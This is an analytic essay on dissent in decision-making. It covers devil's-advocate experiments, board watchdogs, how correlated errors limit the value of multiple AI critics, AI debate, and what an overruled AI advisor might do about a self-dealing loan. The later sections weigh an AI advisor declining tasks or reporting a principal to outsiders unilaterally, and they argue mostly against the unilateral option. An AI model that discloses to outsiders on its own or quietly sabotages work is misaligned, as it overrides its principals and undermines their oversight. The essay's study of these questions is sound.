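Roberto (2012) describes a later experiment with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery. In some groups, the researchers told one member to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. Those groups performed much better than groups without a devil's advocate.

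These results do not show that disagreement itself caused the improvement. Assigning a critic also gives the discussion more structure and tells at least one person to look for mistakes, and either could help even if nobody took the criticism seriously.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues at Berkeley isolated the effect of a dissenter's sincerity by keeping the arguments the same. In their first experiment, which Spirituality & Health describes, participants sat in groups of four behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The participants all favoured a low amount. The researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. Some participants read arguments for a high amount from a member who apparently believed them, while others read the same arguments from a member whom the experimenter had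 asked to play devil's advocate.

Participants who faced an authentic dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether knowing what the devil's advocate really believed would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed objections from a script. The accomplice played either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could.

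Only authentic dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who was known to believe the objections had no such effect, although the only difference from the authentic dissenter was that the experimenter had asked this person to object.

One explanation is that people assigned to argue a position can't be persuaded to drop it, so there is less point in engaging with their arguments. That fits the advocates whose beliefs were unknown or opposed to the assigned position, but not the one who was known to be sincere. Another possibility is that an unrequested objection shows courage. Directors who risk their board seats by objecting show that they hold a strong belief, but if they were asked to object, they may just be doing as they were told.

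One of the main reasons to appoint a critic is to find flaws that everyone else has missed. The experiment could not test this, because the script supplied the devil's advocate's objections. Nemeth and colleagues also counted ideas rather than correct decisions. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Schweiger and colleagues, since an assigned critic may find more problems but be less persuasive about each one.

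### Genuine disagreement and correct decisions

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. They gave each member different information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members initially disagreed succeeded significantly more often, even when nobody had favoured the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the evidence more intensively.

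An objection can therefore be useful even when it is wrong, if it makes people reconsider. Treating every false objection as purely harmful overstates the harm when the principal can reconsider with little effort and still go ahead.

Disagreement is not guaranteed to help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that in a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 12% of groups designed to disagree found the best option, compared with 24% of groups designed to agree. However, the information Stasser and Titus handed out did not reliably produce the intended disagreements.

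Teaching people about their biases does not seem to be a good substitute. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007), such training made groups discuss more information but did not improve their decisions. Real disagreement improved decisions in groups without training.

### What an assigned objection reveals

The main argument for appointing a critic is that it makes objecting safe. Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent* argues that a devil's advocate loses no reputation by disagreeing, because everyone expects it. Morris's theory of advisors who want to look unbiased supports this. In the earlier example, a chairman became more suspicious of a director who objected, even when the objection proved right. If the chairman had ordered the director to object, the chairman would have learned nothing about the director's loyalties from the objection.

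But a mandatory objection would also reveal nothing about the proposal. Suppose again that 20 of a principal's 100 decisions are wrong. If a critic has to oppose all 100, the chance that a given decision is wrong is still 20% after the objection. The principal can learn only from the critic's arguments, which takes time and some ability to judge them.

The principal could also ask the critic, after they argue against a decision, whether they believe their own case. If the critic judges as well as the careful advisor in the earlier example, a sincere objection raises the probability that the decision is a mistake to 69%. But a critic who gives one can again be blamed for disagreeing, because they were only assigned to argue against the decision, not to believe it was wrong.

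### Laboratory boards with watchdogs

A critic can also have a financial stake in being right. Gillette, Noe and Rebello tested this in *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior* (2003) by having students act as seven-member boards. Each board had three "insiders", who knew whether a project was good or bad, and four "watchdogs", who did not. Good and bad projects were equally likely.

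Insiders earned more whenever the board accepted a project, even a bad one. Watchdogs earned $0.70 if the board accepted a good project, nothing if it accepted a bad one and $0.50 if it rejected either kind. A watchdog who knew nothing about a project would therefore reject it, since accepting would earn $0.35 on average. Insiders could get good projects accepted only if the watchdogs trusted them.

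Boards made up entirely of insiders accepted every bad project. When watchdogs had a majority and the researchers reshuffled the boards after each round, the boards always made the right decision. The researchers also tested a penalty that could fall on all the insiders if any of them voted against the others or against the board's decision. In theory the penalty should have mattered, but it had little effect.

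Boards that stayed together did worse. With the penalty in place, they made the right decision on 95% of bad projects but only 60% of good ones, and most of the mistakes on good projects came from one session. Insiders sometimes tricked the watchdogs into accepting a bad project, which made the watchdogs reject more good ones afterward.

*Board structures around the world*, a follow-up by Gillette, Noe and Rebello that used higher payments, tested whether watchdogs should sit with the insiders or on a separate board. The table shows the results for boards that the researchers reshuffled after each round.

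| Board | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Four insiders and three watchdogs, voting together | 61.7% |
| Four insiders, whose proposals go to a separate board of three watchdogs | 80% |
| Three insiders and four watchdogs, voting together | At least 93.3% |
| One insider and six watchdogs, voting together | At least 93.3% |

The separate board could block any project, but it rejected more good ones than the joint boards did. Its members learned how the insiders had voted and could question one representative, whereas watchdogs on a joint board talked with all the insiders. Less contact with the insiders may have made the separate board too cautious, although the boards also differed in size and voting rules.

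The participants were students playing for a few dollars, but the results suggest that a separate critic needs good access to information as well as the power to object. Rauba and colleagues point out that a supervising AI model often lacks such access, because the models it supervises have read documents and produced reasoning that it never sees. An AI critic that receives only another model's final answer is in much the same position as the separate board of watchdogs.

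### How much a second critic adds

Suppose two critics each miss 30% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, they jointly miss 30%, and the second critic adds nothing. For cases in between,

joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each critic's miss rate, and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 30% and r at 0.5, both critics miss the same error 19.5% of the time. That rate would be 9% if their misses were independent, so a moderate correlation removes half the benefit of adding a second critic.

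A second critic can also raise false objections. Suppose each critic wrongly objects to 10% of sound decisions, and the principal again makes 20 wrong decisions and 80 sound ones.

| Critics | Missed objections | False objections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Two independent critics, either of whom can block a decision | 1.8 of 20 | 15.2 of 80 |
| Two independent critics, who must both object to block it | 10.2 of 20 | 0.8 of 80 |
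| Two critics who always agree | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

If either critic can block a decision, adding the second critic prevents 4.2 more bad decisions but blocks 7.2 more good ones. The second critic is worthwhile only if a bad decision does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

### Does a second copy of the same model help?

Two copies of an AI model have the same training, so they lack the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Their answers can still differ, because models usually generate text with some randomness.

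Suppose a model reviews 100 errors. It always misses 20 of them because it lacks the knowledge to catch them, and it misses each of the other 80 one time in eight, so on average it misses 30. If a second copy also reviewed them, both copies would miss the same 20 but only about one of the other 80, leaving about 21 undetected. Adding more copies could not bring that below 20. If the second reviewer were instead a different model with the same miss rate but independent mistakes, nine errors would go undetected.

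However, different models do not necessarily make independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A critic may therefore be most lenient toward mistakes it would have made itself.

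Corporate Board Member's *Beware ‘AI Think’* reports that five leading AI systems gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions. It calls this "groupthink", but groupthink would make the answers more alike. Disagreement on some questions is a good sign for anyone choosing a second critic, though the systems could still share mistakes on others.

A second copy may be more useful against sycophancy than against ignorance. When DeepSeek's model gave in to a persistent user on a factual question, its written reasoning usually still contained the correct fact. A fresh copy that saw only the question would have the same knowledge but face no pressure from the user, so it might well give the right answer. But it would miss any good evidence the user had supplied, so it should receive the evidence without the user's opinions.

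### AI critics and debates

AI critics also have to balance missing real problems against reporting false ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the AI critic caught a similar number of real bugs to the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

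Assigning AI models to disagree has helped judges choose the correct answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

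The debate helped even though its dissent was assigned, since at least one debater in each pair had been told to argue for a wrong answer. This differs from Nemeth's results, perhaps because her participants already had an opinion to defend and these judges did not. The debaters could also quote the text, and a quotation is just as useful from someone who does not believe the argument. A principal who is already attached to a plan might therefore do better to have someone else judge the debate.

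Open discussion between AI models is less reliable. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading other models' reasoning. Discussion sometimes made a group less accurate, even when its stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that a majority vote on the models' separate answers produced most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate.

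A critic should therefore record its opinion before it sees anyone else's. Otherwise, a second critic may read the first one's answer and repeat its mistakes. In the earlier example, this could raise their joint miss rate from 9% to 30%. All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the effects may have changed.

### When the chief executive has a private AI advisor

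A private AI advisor can also weaken the human critics a company already has. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who can consult an AI system instead of the board. They do not test their theoretical conclusions on data from real companies.

In the model, the chief executive finds a possible deal, tries to assess it and then learns whether the assessment was right. If it was wrong, they can ask the board for help or consult the AI system in private. The board gives better advice than the AI system, but asking for it reveals that the chief executive could not assess the deal alone. An independent board may then hire a replacement.

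The main assumptions are:

- The chief executive earns a bonus if the deal succeeds and also values keeping the job.
- The board is more likely than the AI system to solve the problem.
- The company cannot prevent the chief executive from using AI, and the board cannot see when it happens.
- Shareholders choose how independent the board is, and the board acts as one person.
- There is a limit on severance pay, so the company cannot fully compensate a chief executive for being dismissed.

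The chief executive asks the board only if

b × w + (1 − π) × B ≥ k × w + B

Here b is the chance that the board solves the problem, k is the chance that the AI system does, w is the bonus, B is the value of keeping the job, and π is the chance that the board would dismiss a chief executive who asks for help. Ferreira and Li measure board independence by π.

In one of their illustrations, with values scaled up by 1,000, the job is worth 48 to the chief executive and the board solves 60% of problems. Without AI, the best choice for shareholders is a bonus of 40 and a π of 50%. Asking the board is then worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.5 × 48 = 48 to the chief executive, the same as staying silent and keeping the job, so they are just willing to ask.

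Adding an AI system that solves 20% of the problems makes staying silent worth 0.2 × 40 + 48 = 56, so the chief executive stops sharing problems with the directors. Shareholders then choose a friendlier board to restore communication.

| | Without AI | With private AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a successful deal | 40 | 33 |
| Chance of dismissal after asking for help | 50% | 28% |

The chief executive then goes back to asking the board. The AI system changes how the company is run even though nobody uses it for advice, because the chief executive could turn to it instead of the board. The company loses value because it keeps more weak chief executives. These executives gain nothing overall, since their pay falls as their jobs become safer.

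If AI makes the chief executive better at assessing deals, rather than assessing them on its own, boards still become less independent, but the company gains value because its chief executive is more capable. Giving directors AI as well offsets the loss of independence only if it improves the board's advice sufficiently more than it improves the AI system's own advice.

Ferreira and Li cite experiments that make the first step in their argument more plausible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people who could see an AI system's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered many more questions but were right less often, and became much more confident. People with access to AI may therefore be less willing to admit that they need help, though these experiments did not test chief executives dealing with their boards.

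Other assumptions are less realistic. In China, controlling shareholders and managers strongly influence who joins the board, so a company might not choose the level of independence that is best for shareholders as a whole. The AI system in the model also has no tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic system would solve fewer problems, which should make it a weaker substitute for the board, but only if the chief executive noticed that it was solving fewer problems.

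The effect depends on the chief executive consulting the AI system in private. If the board could see the consultation, it would reveal the same weakness as asking the directors, who give better advice. By the same equations, shareholders could then return to a bonus of 40 and a 50% chance of dismissal. A company could log the use of its own AI systems, but a chief executive could still ask a chatbot on a personal phone.

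## What should an AI advisor do when it is overruled?

When a principal overrules an AI advisor, the advisor should usually let the decision stand but make sure its objection reaches whoever supervises that principal. Evidence from company boards suggests this can be worthwhile even when the objection changes nothing at first. Chinese boards passed 92% of the proposals that an independent director opposed, but newspapers, investors, banks and regulators treated the companies differently afterwards.

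### What a losing objection achieves

Jiang and colleagues measured each of these reactions.

| Who reacted | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Articles on the company and the disputed subject, in the week of the dissent | More than four times the normal number |
| Investors | Share price relative to the market, over 21 days around the announcement | Down 2.0% to 2.6% |
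| Banks | New loans over the next year, which average 26.7% of a company's assets | Down 4.9 points |
| Regulators | Chance of a sanction against the company over the next year, normally 7.0% | Up 10.9 points |

The rise in news coverage remained after the researchers subtracted coverage of the same companies in nearby years, when their boards had discussed similar proposals without dissent. Share prices fell further, by 3.0% to 3.5%, at companies where professional investors held few of the shares. Small investors have fewer other sources of information, so they probably learned more from the dissent. Du and colleagues also found that a company's shares fell when its independent directors objected in writing.

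Jiang and colleagues call this "passive monitoring", a term from the economist Jean Tirole. The director gathers information about the company and passes it to others, who can act on it. The director does not have to change the company's course directly.

This works best when the insiders need an outsider's cooperation. After a dissent, companies guaranteed fewer loans for related parties, and a guarantee has no effect unless a bank accepts it. The amount related parties owed the companies did not fall significantly. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because no outsider has to approve such debts.

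Another possible explanation for these results is that directors dissent because they already expect trouble with regulators, and an objection can protect them from personal penalties. In that case, the sanctions would have followed even if everyone had voted yes. Jiang and colleagues think both explanations are probably partly right. They point out that dissent almost automatically triggers an investigation, so it must at least affect when sanctions arrive.

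Directors' foresight does not as easily explain how newspapers and investors reacted. Coverage jumped on the day the company disclosed the dissent, not on the day of the vote, which suggests that people learned something new from the disclosure. The evidence on bank loans is weaker because, although the comparison companies were in the same industry and about equally profitable, a company hiding a problem can look as profitable as a sound one.

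### A loan to the chief executive's own company

Suppose the chief executive of a listed company wants the company to lend 50 million yuan for a year, at 4% interest, to a private company that the chief executive owns. The listed company's AI advisor estimates a 20% chance that the borrower will fail and repay nothing. The expected repayment is therefore 0.8 × 52 = 41.6 million yuan, 8.4 million less than the loan. The advisor objects, but the chief executive decides to go ahead and asks it to draft the board paper and prepare the payment.

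The advisor could respond in several ways, and most of them can be combined.

| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the objection once | Checks that the chief executive has understood it | The chief executive has already heard it |
| Record it | Lets others examine it later | Useless if nobody reads the record |
| Comply | Leaves the decision with the chief executive | Helps a harmful loan go through |
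| Decline to take part | Keeps the advisor out of the harm | An employee or another AI system can do the work |
| Tell someone else | May bring in a person who can stop the loan | Harmful if the advisor is wrong |

Restating the objection gives the chief executive a chance to supply missing facts. If the borrower has just signed a large contract that cuts its chance of failure to 2%, the company can expect to get back about 51 million yuan, and the advisor should withdraw its estimate of an 8.4 million loss. If the chief executive only repeats that the loan is safe, a third warning would add nothing.

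A useful record would contain the 20% estimate, the reasons for it and the chief executive's reply. Overruled objections are also unusually good evidence about an advisor's judgement, because the plan goes ahead and its outcome can be compared with the warning. In a year the company will know whether the borrower repaid this loan, which it couldn't have learned by refusing to lend. One loan proves little, because a borrower with a 20% chance of failure will probably repay. Over 100 such loans, about 20 failures would support the advisor's estimates, and two would discredit them.

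Whether to comply depends on the task. The advisor can calculate a repayment schedule for a loan it considers unwise, or draft a board paper that states who owns the borrower. It should decline to write a paper that hides the ownership, because that would deceive the directors who have to vote. It should not agree to write that paper and then deliberately do it badly, because nobody would know it still objected. A director who loses a vote can resign, but the closest thing an AI system can do is decline the next task.

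### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its central passage on disagreement, in which OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or consequences they have overlooked, and to raise these when appropriate. But the model should not treat its prediction of what users would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people that they are being foolish but letting them go ahead.

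OpenAI's reasons concern who should be in charge. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

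An overruled advisor should not comply with every order. In an earlier edition, dated October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a safer answer. The highest-ranking rules, which nobody can override, included avoiding behaviour that could violate laws. Mowshowitz reports that the new edition, in explaining the purpose of these rules, puts more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information. An advisor following them should refuse to pay out the loan if the law requires a board vote that has not taken place. It should also hesitate to send the chief executive's personal finances to a newspaper.

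The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on human oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that they should flag any disagreement with decisions. These rules mainly cover human supervision of AI systems. Neither account mentions permission for a model to report a user's misconduct to outsiders.

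Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, allows Claude to express disagreement by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. Claude may also report a concern through a channel opened by someone with the authority to do so. It may not use deception or sabotage. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious and that society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. Anthropic concedes that an exemplary human professional might sometimes act differently.

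*The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a similar ranking of Claude's principals, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. But eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic.

Both companies therefore let an advisor object and refuse, but neither wants it to impose its own decision. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers. In one that KIberblick describes, an AI agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. The loan is a harder case because the chief executive has already confirmed the payment and other people will bear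 most of the loss.

### The case for leaving the decision with the principal

The advisor may be wrong about the loan. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had seen in its own models over the previous six months. An advisor can also be right about the figures it has but lack an important document, such as the borrower's new contract. The chief executive might have supplied that contract an hour ago. OpenAI noted in the October 2025 edition that ChatGPT may lose the earlier part of a long conversation, and that the user may not realise this.

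Even an accurate AI advisor would send many false reports if it watched for misconduct everywhere. Suppose it reviews a million business decisions a year, of which 1,000 involve serious misconduct, and it reports 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would make 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports would be right.

Chinese regulators can investigate almost every dissent because there are so few. Jiang and colleagues found 609 board meetings with dissent in nine years, or about 68 a year. They argue that dissent is so informative because it is rare. A regulator who received nearly 11,000 reports a year from one AI system would probably start to ignore them.

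Directors are also less likely than copies of one AI model to all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a human advisor with a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a harmless loan. If these mistakes are independent, there will be about 10 false reports, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose the companies all use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that it misreads a standard clause in loan contracts. The average number of false reports is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000 on the same day.

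A rival could also cause a false report deliberately by forging an email for the advisor to find. The advisor would have fewer ways to check the email than a director, who could phone the supposed sender. An advisor might even report a real company because it mistakes the situation for a test. OpenAI seems to have had this kind of mistake in mind when it told models, in the new Model Spec, to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation.

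Privacy matters for its own sake, but it also improves advice, because people tell an advisor more when they do not expect it to pass the information on. A chief executive who fears exposure may omit awkward facts or ask a chatbot on a personal phone instead, and then the company's advisor cannot object. KIberblick reports that OpenAI now asks models to respect "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for a private answer may not belong in a message to other people.

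### The case for telling others

The argument for respecting a user's choice is strongest when the user will bear the consequences. A café owner who ignores a warning risks their own savings, but the chief executive is risking other people's money and will gain from the loan even if the listed company loses. The other shareholders have not accepted this risk and may not know about it.

The right response also depends on whom the advisor serves. If its principal is the company, the board can still overrule the chief executive's decision to proceed, and telling the board keeps the objection within the company. An advisor that treats whoever is typing as its only principal would miss this option.

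Taking an objection to the board may not be enough. Controlling shareholders often choose the directors, and the Chinese boards passed nearly all the disputed proposals. Most of the consequences came from people outside the boardroom. If an objection stops at a board that the chief executive controls, the shareholders who would lose from the loan have no chance to react. This is the best argument for wider disclosure, and it is stronger when the harm is physical and irreversible.

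But outsiders might react less to dissent from an AI advisor than to dissent from a director. A director who dissents risks losing a board seat, which suggests that the objection is serious. Because an AI system risks nothing comparable, outsiders cannot easily tell its well-founded objections from its routine ones. Published track records could partly make up for this.

### A record that the board has agreed to receive

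The board can decide in advance which objections it wants to see. For example, it could require that the advisor's objections to related-party deals go to the independent directors before the vote. In the loan case, the advisor would tell the chief executive about this rule, send the objection and then continue with any work it can do honestly. The independent directors would decide what to do next.

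This is very different from an advisor that decides alone to write to a regulator.

| | Record for the board | Disclosure the AI decides on alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to report | The board, before any dispute | The AI system, during the dispute |
| Does the chief executive know the rule? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Who sees a mistaken objection first | Directors who can check it | Outsiders who may act on it |
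| Who answers for passing it on | The directors | Nobody, or the developer |

A narrow rule also makes the advisor's objections more reliable, because it limits them to areas where misconduct is more common. Suppose 20% of a company's related-party loans are improper, and the advisor is as accurate as before. Out of 1,000 such loans, it would rightly object to 180 and wrongly object to eight. About 96% of its objections would be right, compared with 8% when it watched every business decision.

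OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users' instructions, so a company that builds its own advisor can put the reporting rule in the developer's instructions. The chief executive, as a user, then cannot cancel the rule by telling the advisor to keep the matter private. This protection fails if the chief executive's staff control the developer's instructions, so the board or its audit committee would need to control them instead.

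The advisor must also put its objection where people can read it. OpenAI explains in the October 2025 edition that some models reason in hidden text, which users and developers do not see except perhaps in summary. A concern that appears only there does not reach the board, just as the user never saw the correction about traffic lights that DeepSeek's model had planned.

The record should cover every attempt, not only the last one. If the advisor objects to the loan 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, a chief executive who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one approval. A board that saw only the approval would think the advisor had supported the loan.

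Directors have reasons to take such a record seriously. Du and colleagues note that Chinese law protects dissenting directors only if the minutes record their objection. A warning in the board's papers would make it harder for the other directors to argue later that nobody had told them about the risk. The independent directors can also check the advisor's claims. Since 2005, they have been able to hire an outside accounting firm to inspect a doubtful decision if they all agree that an audit is necessary.

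If the directors confirm the problem and the loan still goes ahead, they can vote against it, and in China the company must then publish their dissent. The advisor's objection would reach shareholders and regulators through people who have examined the evidence and can answer questions about it. If every director ignores the objection, shareholders still won't learn of it. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to publish their advisors' objections to related-party deals, as China already does for directors' dissent. Companies might respond by choosing an advisor that rarely objects, or by not consulting one about such deals. The rule would therefore also have to require companies to consult an advisor and to let someone other than the chief executive choose it.
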